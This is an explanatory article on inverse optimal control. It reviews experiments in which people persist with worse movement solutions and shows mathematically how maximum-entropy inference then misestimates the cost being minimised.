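# Locally optimal demonstrators and the costs that inverse optimal control infers from them

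## Inferring a cost from continuous movements

Inverse optimal control is a family of methods for inferring a cost, the quantity that a person, animal or program is trying to minimise, from its movements alone. In ordinary optimal control, an engineer instead specifies the cost, such as a mixture of time and effort, and a computer searches for the movement that minimises it. In machine learning, the inverse problem is called inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers usually speak of a reward to maximise, which is a cost with its sign reversed. Researchers who study human motor control use these methods to find out which quantities the nervous system tries to minimise. Roboticists use them to copy a skill or to predict where a person's arm will go next.

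All such methods need some assumption about how good the observed movements are, and "optimal" is too imprecise to state it. For example, a hand sliding across a tabletop towards a target might have to avoid an obstacle that stands a little to the right of the straight line. The way round on the left is shorter, but the hand could still go right, close along the obstacle's edge. Any small change to that path would make the movement worse, because the path would either get longer or run into the obstacle. The same is true of the path on the left, which is the better of the two. Warburton, Brookes and colleagues (2024) observed similar behaviour in *Getting stuck in a rut as an emergent feature*, where people kept steering a cursor past the same side of an obstacle after that side had come to need the larger movement.

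### Trajectories, costs and valleys

A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one movement: for an arm, the joint angles and velocities at each instant and the torques that drive them. The cost, written C, assigns a single number to each trajectory τ. Most work builds it as a weighted sum,

C(τ) = w₁Φ₁(τ) + w₂Φ₂(τ) + …

where each Φ is a feature, i.e. a measurable property of the trajectory such as its length, and each w is a weight, the number that fixes how much the feature counts. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used seven features to describe people pointing at a vertical bar, among them hand speed, mechanical energy, joint acceleration and the rate at which joint torques change. The researcher picks the features beforehand. The weights are the unknowns,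 and the person, animal or program whose movements supply the evidence is the demonstrator.

A trajectory is a local optimum if no small change improves it, and a global optimum if no other trajectory is better. In the tabletop scene, each way round contains a local optimum, but only the left one is global. Here, a trapped demonstrator is one whose trajectory is a local but not a global optimum of its own cost. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poor route.

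Orthey, Frész and Toussaint (2019), in *Motion Planning Explorer*, define local minima using a routine that makes small improvements to a path until none remains. A local minimum is a path that the routine leaves unchanged, and two paths belong to the same group if the routine turns both into the same local minimum. That group is the basin of the local optimum. Basins depend on the routine, since one that takes small steps and one that takes large steps may turn the same starting path into different local minima. A robot's programmer knows which routine it uses, but nobody knows how people improve their movements, so describing a human demonstrator's basins always involves some guesswork.

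Basins are easy to confuse with homotopy classes, which depend only on the obstacles. Two trajectories belong to the same homotopy class if one can be continuously deformed into the other with its endpoints fixed and without crossing an obstacle, the definition adopted in *Combining Homotopy Methods and Numerical Optimal Control to Solve Motion Planning Problems* (Bergman and Axehill, 2017). On the tabletop there are two classes, left and right, ignoring paths that loop all the way round. A free-standing obstacle adds classes, but one that juts out from the workspace wall need not, because there is only one way past it.

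### Why an obstacle makes a second valley

Many inverse methods begin from convex costs, for which a demonstrator cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. A cost is convex when the average of two trajectories has a cost no higher than the average of their costs. If a better trajectory existed, a small step towards it would therefore lower the cost, so a trajectory that no small step improves must be the best possible. *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* (Bečanović, Miller and colleagues, 2022) assumes convex features and a convex set of possible movements, so every local minimiser in its setting is also a global one.

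The average of the left and right paths on the tabletop runs through the obstacle. If the obstacle is a forbidden region, the average of two permissible movements is therefore not permissible. Obstacles "puncture holes in the free space", as *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2024) puts it. Other models include the obstacle as a term in the cost. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025), for example, uses a quadratic penalty that applies within a set margin of the obstacle. The averaged path is then allowed but, if the penalty is steep enough, has a higher cost than either original path. Convexity fails in both versions, and forbidden or higher-cost paths separate two local minima.

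De Groot and colleagues note that the initial guess determines which of possibly many local optima a solver returns, and that it is generally unclear how far that optimum is from the best one. The initial guess has the same effect in models of the human arm. In *Stochastic Optimal Control for Modeling Reaching Movements in the Presence of Obstacles*, Singh, Berman and Nisky (2017) make their problem tractable by replacing the curved edge of each obstacle with a straight boundary placed according to the initial guess. This boundary keeps the search on the side where it started. To get a movement on the other side, they have to supply another guess, so they store one for each homotopy class.

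A homotopy class can contain more than one local optimum, so knowing which side of an obstacle the hand passed does not always identify the basin its path was in. Suppose a tall bottle stands on the table and the hand can leave the surface. A path round the left of the bottle can then be moved over the cap to the right without touching anything, so the left and right paths belong to the same homotopy class. They are still separate local optima of length, because lifting either path slightly makes it longer. Orthey and colleagues illustrate the same possibility with distinct minima around an obstacle in three dimensions, and Orthey and Toussaint (2020), in *Visualizing Local Minima in Multi-Robot Motion Planning using Multilevel Morse Theory*, state the general point that grouping paths by the minimum they converge to is finer than grouping them by topology. In the tabletop example, side and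 basin coincide, and "the longer side" is shorthand for the worse basin.

### From movements to probabilities

In its simplest form, the inverse problem is to find weights under which the observed trajectory is optimal. This problem has too many solutions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that setting every weight to zero makes any behaviour optimal, and that doubling all the weights never changes which trajectory is best. The problem can also have no useful solution, because real movements are noisy and rarely exactly optimal.

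Ziebart and colleagues met both difficulties with a probability model. Their demonstrators were 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and their data were satellite-positioning traces covering more than 100,000 miles. They looked for a probability distribution over routes whose average features match those of the routes the drivers took. Many distributions do, so they chose the one with the greatest entropy, i.e. the one with no preference among routes beyond what the matching requires. In terms of cost, it is

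P(τ) = exp(−C(τ)) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(−C(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′.

Trajectories of equal cost are equally probable, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. For continuous movements, P is a probability density and the sum becomes an integral.

Z is the partition function. Its job is to make the probabilities add up to one, and to do that it has to run over every trajectory the demonstrator could have made, including those nobody has ever seen. Z cancels when one compares two trajectories under fixed weights: their odds are simply exp of the difference in cost. It does not cancel when one fits the weights, because Z changes with them. The quantity to maximise is

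log P(τ) = −C(τ) − log Z,

so weights can do well by making the observed trajectory cheap or by making the alternatives dear. A likelihood of this kind, with Z taken over all trajectories, is globally normalised.

Z can be computed for a road map. The number of routes grows exponentially with their length, but a recursion that works backwards from the destination, one road segment at a time, sums over them without listing them. Ziebart and colleagues ran it on a network of more than 300,000 segments, though they restricted the sum to a class of reasonably good routes to save time. A hand moves continuously, so using the same recursion would require dividing its possible states into a grid. An arm with two joints has four state coordinates, two angles and two velocities, and a hundred values for each makes a hundred million cells. A third joint raises the number to a trillion. Levine and Koltun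 found the grid version of the method intractable for simulated arms of more than two links.

Everyone who works with continuous movements therefore replaces Z. Levine and Koltun use only the shape of the cost near the observed trajectory, which gives a local likelihood. Others sum over a finite sample of trajectories. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti acknowledge that sampling can miss trajectories with a higher probability than the demonstration itself. People mostly adopted these two replacements as engineering compromises, but both also change what the method assumes about the demonstrator.

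### How random is the demonstrator?

The model also makes an assumption about how random the demonstrator is, which is set by the overall scale of the cost rather than by a separate parameter. Multiplying every weight by five does not change the ranking of trajectories or the optimum, but a trajectory whose cost was originally one unit lower than another's goes from being about 2.7 times as probable to about 148 times as probable. When the weights are near zero, all trajectories are about equally likely. As the weights grow, the probability concentrates on the global optimum. Levine and Koltun describe the resulting behaviour as "more deterministic when the stakes are high".

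Multiplying the true cost by a positive constant doesn't change which trajectories are more probable, so the best trajectory on the longer side remains less probable than the best one on the shorter side. The model can account for a demonstrator who is sloppy, or one who is precise and takes the shorter side, but it can't naturally account for one who is precise and takes the longer side.

It is therefore important to distinguish the effect of being trapped from random scatter. Human movements vary from one attempt to the next. Singh and colleagues, following earlier work on motor control, model this variation as noise whose standard deviation grows in proportion to the control signal. In the pointing data that Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues analysed, repeated movements resemble one another, with more variation in joint velocity than in joint position. Such scatter leaves a movement in its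 own basin and tends to average out over many attempts. A trapped demonstrator's detour does not average out, because the hand may pass on the longer side twenty times in a row, with small variations around the same poor path. The maximum entropy model multiplies the probabilities of separate demonstrations, so either those twenty passes count as twenty independent unlikely events or the weights have to change.

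A demonstrator may also take the longer side because it is minimizing a different cost from the one the researcher has in mind. If there is a full glass of water near the shorter path, someone who wants to avoid a spill will go the other way, and the longer path is the global optimum for that person. An observer who records only the hand sees the same trajectory as before.

Existing checks on the features cannot by themselves separate these cases. Bečanović and colleagues propose measuring how far an observed movement lies from the nearest movement that is globally optimal under some choice of weights. If the distance is large, they conclude that the features are wrong and need redesigning. That is sound where costs are convex, but when there is an obstacle, a demonstrator stuck in a local optimum can produce the same large distance even if the features are good. Richer costs make the cases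 even harder to separate. When Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues let the weights differ across eight phases of a pointing movement, the average error on the movements used for fitting fell from 10.4 to 5.6 degrees of joint angle. They take this as a sign that people shift their priorities in mid-reach, which is plausible in a task without obstacles. In a task with obstacles, a cost that flexible could just as well fit a detour caused by a local optimum, and the detour would be mistaken for a preference.

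When the hand takes the longer side on the tabletop, a globally normalised likelihood compares its path with the shorter one, while a local likelihood compares it only with nearby paths. What cost function do we infer with each likelihood, and how close is it to the one the demonstrator was actually minimising?

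## Evidence that people settle on the worse of two solutions

The choice of likelihood matters only if real demonstrators sometimes stick with the worse of two solutions. People did this in several experiments, but in most of these, either the solution they stuck with was only slightly worse or nobody had asked them to look for a better one.

### An obstacle that moves in small steps

Warburton and colleagues had 152 adults slide a stylus up a tablet screen to a checkpoint 140 mm away, past a rectangular obstacle halfway along. The obstacle was 30 mm wide and could appear in any of 29 positions, about 2.4 mm apart. Participants had up to two seconds to set off after it appeared, and then half a second to reach the checkpoint. They also had to remember a colour and, after the checkpoint, pick the target of that colour out of three. Hitting the obstacle ended the trial, and a successful trial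 earned one point whichever side of the obstacle the stylus had passed.

Each person faced every obstacle position three times: once as the obstacle moved step by step from left to right, once as it moved from right to left, and once in random order. When the obstacle is on the left, the path around its right side is shorter, so people start a left-to-right sweep by going right. The two paths are equally long when the obstacle reaches the centre, and after that the left one is shorter. People kept to the side they had been using, so the direction of the sweep had a large effect on which side they took at a given position. It would have had no effect if they had chosen afresh on every trial. The tendency to repeat the previous choice after circumstances have made another one better is called hysteresis.

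Warburton and colleagues measured the effect of obstacle order in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of going right and the probability of going left, which is zero for an even split. With the obstacle at the centre, the log odds of going right were 4.70 higher in the left-to-right sweep than in the right-to-left sweep, which makes the odds about 110 times as high. Compared with random order, the left-to-right sweep shifted the log odds by 2.52 towards the right, and the right-to-left sweep shifted them by 2.18 towards the left. If random order gave an even split, about 93% of people went right in the left-to-right sweep and about 10% in the right-to-left sweep.

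Two further experiments, with 20 people each, made the task less demanding. In one, participants had to look at the obstacle for 1.5 seconds before leaving the start point, and hysteresis fell to 0.89. In the other, only one target appeared after the checkpoint, so participants no longer had to remember the colour, and hysteresis fell to 3.54.

A single trial produces some of the effect. In the random block of the main experiment, the log odds of going right at the centre were 1.51 higher if the person had gone right on the previous trial. That is well below 4.70, so the bias seems to build up over several trials.

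People also started sooner when they could repeat their previous choice. In the main experiment, they started after about 388 milliseconds in the sweeps and 417 in random order. Within the random block, they started 22 milliseconds sooner when they repeated a side than when they switched. Enforced waiting removed the time saving in the sweeps and most of the hysteresis. In the easier task, the time saving grew to between 38 and 49 milliseconds, but the hysteresis shrank.

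### How long a detour people accept

The log odds at the centre measure how strong the bias is, but not how much it lengthens people's paths, because both ways round the obstacle are equally long there. Persistence puts people on the longer path only once the obstacle has passed the centre, and the extra distance depends on where they switch.

The model that Warburton and colleagues fitted to the choices gives a rough answer. It assigns each side a value,

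V = s_c × (140 mm / path length) + s_b × b,

where b is a bias between 0 and 1 that grows with every success on that side. The probability of going left is exp(V_left) / (exp(V_left) + exp(V_right)). For the path length they used the shortest parabola that clears the obstacle. In the main experiment the fitted scale of the cost term, s_c, was 39.26 and that of the bias term, s_b, was 2.69.

After a long run of successes on one side, b is close to 1 for that side and close to 0 for the other. The two sides then have equal value when their length terms differ by 2.69/39.26, or about 0.069. In this task, this happens when the obstacle is between nine and ten millimetres past the centre, or about four steps. The longer route is then about 151 mm and the shorter one about 141 mm, so people accepted a detour of roughly 10 mm, or 7%, before they were as likely to switch as to stay. The same calculation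 gives about 4 mm with enforced waiting and 7 mm in the easier task. These figures are somewhat high because any failed trial along the way lowers the bias.

Participants had to cover the distance in under half a second, so at the same average speed a 10 mm detour adds less than 40 milliseconds. They also set off about 30 milliseconds sooner in the sweeps. Someone trying to minimise the total time from seeing the obstacle to reaching the checkpoint would therefore lose almost no time by staying on the old side.

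### Two ways to steady a wrist

Ganesh, Haruno and colleagues (2010), in *Motor Memory and Local Minimization of Error and Effort, Not Global Optimization*, found that people persisted with the worse solution even when it took much more effort. They strapped each participant's forearm to a motor-driven device that shook the wrist, and asked the participant to keep the movement within three degrees. During each 110-second trial, the shaking slowed from 6.5 to 4 cycles per second. Participants could relax the muscles on both sides of the wrist or tense them together, which is called co-contraction. Without telling participants, the researchers used the electrical activity of these muscles to set the size of the shaking. A low range and a high range of co-contraction kept the wrist within the limit, but levels in between made it shake too much.

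Five people did a version in which the two solutions differed by about 40% of a person's maximum co-contraction. Ten others did a version in which the gap narrowed during the trial.

The design makes it unusually clear which solution is worse. The researchers arranged for the wrist to move about equally in both bands, so any cost that rises with error and effort has its global optimum in the low band and another local optimum in the high band, however a person weighs error against effort. Ranking the solutions in the obstacle task requires assuming that people care about path length.

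Participants alternated between sets of three free trials and sets of three forced ones. For the first five seconds of a forced trial, they had to hold their co-contraction, shown as a bar on the screen, at 30% or 70% of maximum. The bar then disappeared, and they could do anything that kept the wrist steady. The first forced set started participants in the band they had not chosen, and the second started them in the one they had. After each forced set, co-contraction in the free trials followed the same course as in the forced ones. All five people in the first group stayed in the high band after the researchers started them there, although they had already done the task in the low band with far less effort.

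Participants did reduce their effort within a band. As the shaking slowed, a participant in the second version could reduce co-contraction by 0.118% of maximum per second without the wrist moving any more than before. On average, participants reduced it by 0.252% per second, more than twice as fast, and so accepted slightly larger wrist movements to save effort. Those in the high band come close to the definition of a trapped demonstrator, because they saved effort within that band but did not switch to the low band, where they could have saved much more.

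People in the second group also crossed the barrier between the two solutions to return to a remembered pattern, which the definition does not lead one to expect. After starting a forced trial in one band, they tended to drift back to the band they had used before, crossing the levels at which the wrist shook too much. Three of the ten jumped to the low band and seven to the high one, which took more effort. They repeated the jump in the free trials that followed, at about the same shaking frequency each time.

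The forced trials may have hinted at what the experimenters wanted. Ganesh and colleagues tested five more people, who did only free trials. When the shaking suddenly returned to an earlier frequency, they went back to the co-contraction they had used at that frequency, even though their current level would have kept the wrist within the limit. This partly answers the objection, because nobody had prescribed the levels they repeated, but it doesn't show that people would return to a costlier band without first being pushed there. It also matters that the instructions never mentioned effort. Eight of the ten people in the second group said afterwards that their only strategy was to keep the wrist inside the target.

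### Habits in the use of muscles

De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (*Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal*, 2012) tested whether people find a new optimum when their muscles change. Fifteen volunteers, including two of the researchers, moved a cursor to 16 targets by pushing with a fixed wrist. A computer could calculate the cursor's position from the electrical activity of five wrist muscles, so the researchers could change what a muscle appeared to do.

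The researchers removed one muscle's effect on the cursor for six people, so using that muscle took effort and achieved nothing. Yet its activity rose to 2.87 times the earlier level and did not fall over 768 trials, about an hour and a half of practice. People reached the targets by pushing harder and in a different direction, with their muscles working in the usual proportions. When the researchers instead made one muscle's output noisy, people went on using it as before.

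A third experiment temporarily weakened a real muscle by stimulating it electrically while a weight stretched it. The muscle's activity rose to 1.80 times its earlier level, whereas the optimal level was 1.17 times. The last experiment tested whether people were unable to produce the required activity patterns. The computer treated the wrist as if the palm faced up when it faced down. Participants used a suitable pattern when their palm was up, but in this experiment they stayed closer to their usual palm-down pattern.

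De Rugy and colleagues conclude that people recall a pattern that is good enough instead of computing the best one. *Learning us muscles* (2021), a later review, makes the same case for movement in general. It argues that people learn programs by trial and error, recall them and interpolate between them.

Unlike the failure in the wrist-shaking task, these habits could be improved by a small change. If a muscle has no effect on the cursor, relaxing it slightly saves effort without making the movement less accurate. Assuming that effort is part of the cost, these people had not reached even a local optimum, so an inverse method that assumes local optimality would also infer the wrong cost from their movements. Perhaps people find it easier to relax all their muscles together, as they did when steadying the wrist, than to change how much each muscle works relative to the others.

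### Why people repeat themselves

People may plan a movement by improving the last one in small steps. This local search would leave them in whichever basin they started from. *The gradient of the reinforcement landscape influences sensorimotor learning* (2019) provides some support for this idea. In that study, people learned where to aim a reach from rewards that rose steeply on one side and gently on the other. A model that explored only near its current aim and used only recent rewards predicted well which slope people would climb.

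In the obstacle task, however, pure local search predicts too much persistence. Both ways around the obstacle remain local optima for nearly the whole sweep, so a purely local planner would keep to the old side almost to the end, but people switched after about four steps. The jumps between bands in the wrist task are also hard to explain by local search alone. People must at least sometimes compare solutions on opposite sides of a barrier.

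A second explanation is that reusing a plan saves the time or mental effort of making a new one. On this view, the true cost includes a planning term that the researcher has left out. With that term included, the familiar, longer path may have the lowest cost, in which case the person taking it is not trapped.

Valyear, Fitzpatrick and Dundon (2018), in *Now and then*, tested this idea by letting people reach for targets with either hand. People favoured the hand they had just used, and they started sooner when they used it again. Across 40 right-handers, those with a stronger bias tended to save more time (r = 0.32, or about a tenth of the variance). The bias appeared for targets near the midline and was negligible for targets far to the side, where one hand is clearly better placed.

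In *Which factors influence plan reuse in a sequential posture selection task?*, Schütz (2025) had people open a column of drawers in order and estimated how much of each hand posture they carried over from the previous drawer. The share was 13.1% for neighbouring drawers and 7.7% when the distance doubled. An earlier study by Schütz and a colleague found that the share fell from 20% in an ordered sequence to 2% in a random one. People apparently reuse less of a plan when it suits the next movement less well, as one would expect if they were weighing the planning they save against the extra physical effort.

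An argument in the same article limits this explanation. When a task offers only two postures, people switch once per sweep, so they need one new plan wherever they switch. To minimise the total cost, they should switch at the point that is physically best. Instead, the switching point depends on the direction of the sweep, from which Schütz infers that people weigh costs only from one trial to the next. The same argument applies to the moving obstacle, where keeping to the old side for four more steps only postpones the new plan. Savings in planning are even less able to explain the wrist task, because it is hard to believe that making a new plan would take more effort than nearly two minutes of much greater muscle tension.

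Warburton and colleagues favour a third explanation, that people learn from experience how likely each action is to succeed. In their model, a success on one side moves that side's bias b 32% of the way towards 1, while a failure, or a trial on the other side, reduces b by 32%. The influence of any one trial therefore halves after about two more trials. They see the faster starts as a by-product of this learning. If the brain gathers evidence for each side until one reaches a threshold, the side with a head start reaches it sooner, and a person who has to wait has more time to take the path length into account.

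Choices simulated from the model match the observed ones well, but Warburton and colleagues fitted it separately to each experiment. The bias scale s_b fell from 2.69 to 1.09 with enforced waiting and to 1.87 in the easier task, while the cost scale s_c hardly changed (41.96 and 37.63). Waiting evidently reduced the influence of past choices without making people more sensitive to path length. The model's equations do not include time, so the lower s_b describes this effect without explaining it.

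### What would separate the explanations

If people learn from success, hitting the obstacle on one side should make them less willing to go that way again, but a failure need not have this effect if they are only avoiding the effort of planning. The fitted model does not distinguish these explanations, because it lowers a side's bias by the same proportion after a failure as after a trial on the other side. Warburton and colleagues doubt that people treat these two cases alike. They cite an earlier experiment in which researchers secretly changed people's success rates and their choice of hand changed accordingly.

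The effect of waiting counts against pure local search, which stays in its basin however long it runs, so waiting time might help identify trapped demonstrators. The effect does not distinguish between the other two explanations, because people who wait can both make a new plan without losing time and gather more evidence about the path lengths.

If persistence and faster starts both came from savings in planning, we would expect them to rise and fall together. They did so only weakly across individuals in the hand-choice experiment, and in the obstacle task they moved in opposite directions when the task became easier. The obstacle result is some evidence against the planning explanation, but it compares different groups of people, one of which had only 20 members.

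### Where persistence is weak or absent

People do not always repeat their previous solution. In *Inverse hysteresis effects in a real and virtual environment*, Schütz (2026) had people walk between two poles while the gap widened or narrowed in steps of 5 cm. Schütz expected that as the gap widened, people would keep turning their shoulders for longer than necessary. Instead they went back to walking straight a little early, and when the gap narrowed, people started to turn a little early. The switch came at 130.3% of shoulder width when the gap widened and 133.2% when it narrowed, a very small difference that appeared with both real and virtual poles. Schütz suggests that one reason may be that reusing a plan takes more effort when the whole body has to move. The task is not a direct test of trapping, because people can turn their shoulders by any amount and there may be no barrier between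 solutions.

Evidence from sequences of choices is also mixed. In *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025), 94% of participants used a familiar sequence of actions more than any other, and they sometimes used it when another would have earned more. However, direct tests for an effect of repetition were inconclusive, and the evidence for that effect comes from comparing computational models.

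With long practice, people often end up close to the best solution. *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion* (McAllister, Chen and Selinger, 2025) reviews nearly a century of research in which people mostly walk and run in ways that minimise energy use. On a treadmill that gradually speeds up, people start to run at about 5% below the speed at which running begins to use less energy than walking, and the switching point depends on whether the belt is speeding up or slowing down. These departures from the optimum use only 1–2% more energy and do not occur over ordinary ground. When people have a fixed time to cover a distance, they mix walking and running in roughly the way that uses the least energy, even though each gait has its own local minimum of energy use. Ganesh and colleagues offer a counterexample from high jumping, which they admit is crude. Athletes spent years refining the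 straddle technique before Dick Fosbury introduced a more efficient one in the 1960s.

The experiments that found persistence were short, and most were small. The obstacle task took about ten minutes, and each sweep included every position only once. Ganesh and colleagues tested groups of five and ten for about an hour in a task with almost no movement, and they say it is unclear how the result would apply to ordinary movements. The muscle experiments each tested five to seven people for up to about two hours. None of the experiments followed people over days of practice.

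It can also be hard to establish which of two solutions is worse. Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs*, inferred a cost for each of eight people from a simple steering task and used it to predict how that person would steer near a virtual cliff. The predictions had the right general pattern, but the data did not establish that people were minimising the same cost in both settings. *Effect of changes in the arm physical parameters on the minimum torque-change trajectories of human reaching movements* (2026) reports that the global optimum for simulated reaches was hard to identify because several local optima had nearly equal costs but very different trajectories. The two ways round the obstacle differ by 7% in path length, so a modest error in the assumed cost could reverse their ranking. The ranking of the two wrist solutions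 is much more reliable, because it holds for any cost that increases with error and effort.

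## How a globally normalised likelihood shifts the cost

If a hand keeps to the longer side out of habit, inference with a globally normalised likelihood overestimates the cost of the shorter side. This error, called the cost shift, affects the standard form of inverse optimal control, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches.

### How unvisited trajectories push the weights

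Differentiating the log-likelihood, −C(τ) − log Z, with respect to one weight gives

∂ log P(τ) / ∂wₖ = E[Φₖ] − Φₖ(τ).

E[Φₖ] is the feature's average over all trajectories, each counted by its probability under the current weights. It comes from Z, because raising wₖ shrinks each term exp(−C) in proportion to that trajectory's Φₖ. With several demonstrations, the average observed feature replaces Φₖ(τ). A fitting program therefore raises a weight when the model's trajectories have more of the feature than the demonstrator's, lowers it when they have less, and stops when the two match. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the same rule with the opposite sign, because it uses rewards instead of costs.

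The same derivative can be written as a sum over the alternatives:

∂ log P(τ) / ∂wₖ = Σ P(τ′) × (Φₖ(τ′) − Φₖ(τ)).

Each trajectory τ′ changes a feature's weight in proportion to its probability times the difference between its value of that feature and the observed trajectory's. A high-cost trajectory has almost no probability, so it has little effect. A trajectory with lower cost than the observed one has a large effect, even if we have never seen the demonstrator take it. On the tabletop, the left path is shorter than the observed path on the right, so it lowers the length weight. If the left path also has more of some other feature, such as closeness to the body, it raises that feature's weight. Both changes make the left path less probable relative to the observed one, and they continue until the model's average features match the observed ones.

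Changing the weights in this way is right if the demonstrator considered the short path and rejected it, but if the demonstrator never considered it, the new weights account for a rejection that did not happen.

Although the demonstrator's cost has several local minima, the log-likelihood is concave in the weights, because its second derivative with respect to a weight is minus the variance of that weight's feature under the model. The fitting program therefore cannot get stuck at an inferior local maximum, so a better optimiser would not help.

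### Movement within a basin and choice of basin

The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its basin B multiplied by the probability of the trajectory given that basin. In logarithms,

log P(τ) = log P(τ | B) + log P(B).

If Z_B is the part of Z that comes from trajectories in B, the first term equals −C(τ) − log Z_B and the second equals log Z_B − log Z, so they sum exactly to −C(τ) − log Z.

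The first term is high when the trajectory lies near the bottom of its own valley, as a trapped demonstrator's does. The second compares the whole valley with all the others. Its size depends on how deep and how wide each valley is, which one can estimate by treating the cost near each local optimum as quadratic:

Z_B ≈ exp(−C_B) × (2π)^(d/2) / √det H_B.

Here C_B is the cost at the bottom of the valley, d is the number of independent ways in which a trajectory can vary, and H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of the cost, which describes how steeply the valley rises. With one valley on each side of the obstacle, the log odds of the long side are

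log [P(long) / P(short)] = −(C_long − C_short) + ½ log (det H_short / det H_long).

A wide valley can thus make up for being shallow. If both valleys are equally steep, only the difference in cost remains.

The choice of basin can provide evidence about the cost that movement within the basin does not. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that demonstrations are more informative when one can assume they are globally optimal. Suppose a person dislikes passing on the left, and this adds the same constant to the cost of every path on that side. The constant doesn't change the shape of the cost within either basin, so it leaves log P(τ | B) unchanged and affects only log P(B). That term is therefore the only evidence for the preference, but it is misleading if the person passes on the right out of habit.

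### A worked example with two routes

Suppose the short route on the left has length 1.0 and the long route on the right has length 1.3. The true cost is 10 per unit of length, and the valleys are equally steep. The long route costs 3 more than the short one, so its probability under the model is 1/(1 + e³), or 4.7%. This 30% detour is much longer than the roughly 7% that people accepted in the moving-obstacle task, but the round numbers make the effect easy to follow.

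Suppose a researcher records only which route people take and fits only the length weight. If a share p of trials goes by the long route, the best-fitting weight is

w = log((1 − p)/p) / 0.3.

When people take the long route in 20% of trials, the inferred weight on path length is 4.6 instead of 10. At 50% it is zero, as if length did not matter. Above 50% it is negative, which would mean that people prefer long paths, and a robot minimising this cost would seek out detours.

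Occasional trapping is enough to cause a sizeable error, because the long route is otherwise rare. If a person is stuck on the long route in 5% of trials and follows the model in the rest, the share of long-route trials roughly doubles, from 4.7% to 9.5%, and the inferred weight falls from 10 to 7.5.

A recording of the whole movement also shows how much the paths vary within each side, which is further evidence about the length weight. Suppose this variation is exactly what a weight of 10 implies. In the quadratic approximation, it adds d/20 to the average length, whereas a model with weight w expects it to add d/(2w). The fit stops when observed and expected lengths match:

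0.3p + d/20 = 0.3q + d/(2w),

where q is the share of long-route trials that the model expects at weight w. With p at 50%, the solution is about 5.1 if paths can vary in two independent ways and 8.0 if they can vary in ten. The second fit is a compromise that describes neither part of the data well. It expects the long route in only 8% of trials, and it expects the variance around each path to be a quarter larger than it is.

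The more the variation within a side fixes the length weight, the more the fit gains from a feature that can explain the choice of side instead. Let the researcher add the feature "passes on the left", which equals 1 on what is the short side here and 0 on the other, and give it a weight v. With the length weight held at 10, the log odds of the long route become v − 3, so the best fit is

v = 3 + log(p/(1 − p)).

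The false penalty is the true difference in cost plus the observed log odds of taking the long route. When people take the long route 50% of the time, the penalty is 3, which exactly cancels the short route's advantage. If they take it every time, no finite penalty is large enough, and the reported penalty depends on whatever stops the optimiser, such as a limit on the size of the weights.

A cost like this does the most harm in a new scene. Suppose the obstacle moves so that both routes are the same length. The true cost predicts an even split, but a cost with a penalty of 3 on the left route predicts that 95% of trials will go right.

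| Share of trials on the long route | Length weight, fitted alone | Penalty on the left, with length weight 10 | Predicted share going right when routes are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 1.6 | 83% |
| 50% | 0 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 80% | −4.6 | 4.4 | 99% |
| 100% | no finite value | no finite value | 100% |

The shift is larger for more precise demonstrators. A hand that hardly strays from its local optimum implies a high length weight. If that weight is 100 instead of 10, the long route costs 30 more than the short one, so explaining an even split between them requires a penalty of 30 on the short route.

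Features that don't explicitly encode the side can also absorb the error, because joint angles, distance from the body and closeness to a table edge all tend to differ between the two routes. Levine and Koltun demonstrated a failure of this general kind in a simulation, which the next section describes. The calculation also assumes that Z includes the short route, which an estimate of Z from sampled trajectories may miss.

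The false penalty can improve short-term predictions. If the person's habit carries over to the new scene, they may well go right most of the time, and the shifted cost will predict this better than the true cost. The prediction fails once the habit changes. The shifted cost is also a poor guide for a robot meant to do what the person was trying to do, because the robot would give up a shorter path to avoid a side that nobody minds.

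### Why more data do not help

Like the detour itself, the error in the cost does not average out over many trials, because the estimate converges on the best fit that a wrong model allows. Lecture notes from Stanford give the short version of the argument. Let g be the true distribution of the data and f the model with parameters θ. Over many observations, the average log-likelihood approaches

E[log f(X | θ)] = E[log g(X)] − D(g ‖ f),

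where the averages run over data from g, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another that is zero only when they are the same. The first term on the right does not depend on θ, so maximising the likelihood means minimising the divergence. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Huber and White with the proof that the estimate converges to this minimum under suitable conditions. Statisticians call the limit the pseudo-true parameter, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that relying on it "can be dangerous if the scientific parameter was something else".

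In the two-route example, the scientific parameter is the length weight, which is 10. Suppose the trials are independent and the demonstrator takes the long route in half of them. A fit to route choices alone then gives a 95% confidence interval for the weight of 0 ± 1.3 after 100 trials and 0 ± 0.13 after 10,000, so more data only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Checking how well the model fits the choices would not reveal the problem either. A length weight of zero predicts the even split that the researcher observed, so the divergence is zero. The problem is easier to detect in the fit that also uses the variation within each side, because that fit predicts the long route in 8% of trials and people took it in 50%. Such a mismatch shows that something in the model is wrong, but a missing feature could equally be the cause.

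New scenes can correct part of the error. If the short route is on the left in half of the scenes and on the right in the other half, and people get stuck on the long route equally often in both, the false penalty on the left disappears. The inferred length weight is still too low, because people take the long route in both kinds of scene.

### When the inference is right

A defender of the method can argue that these fits are correct, because a person who takes a 30% longer route half the time either cares little about length or has some other reason to go that way.

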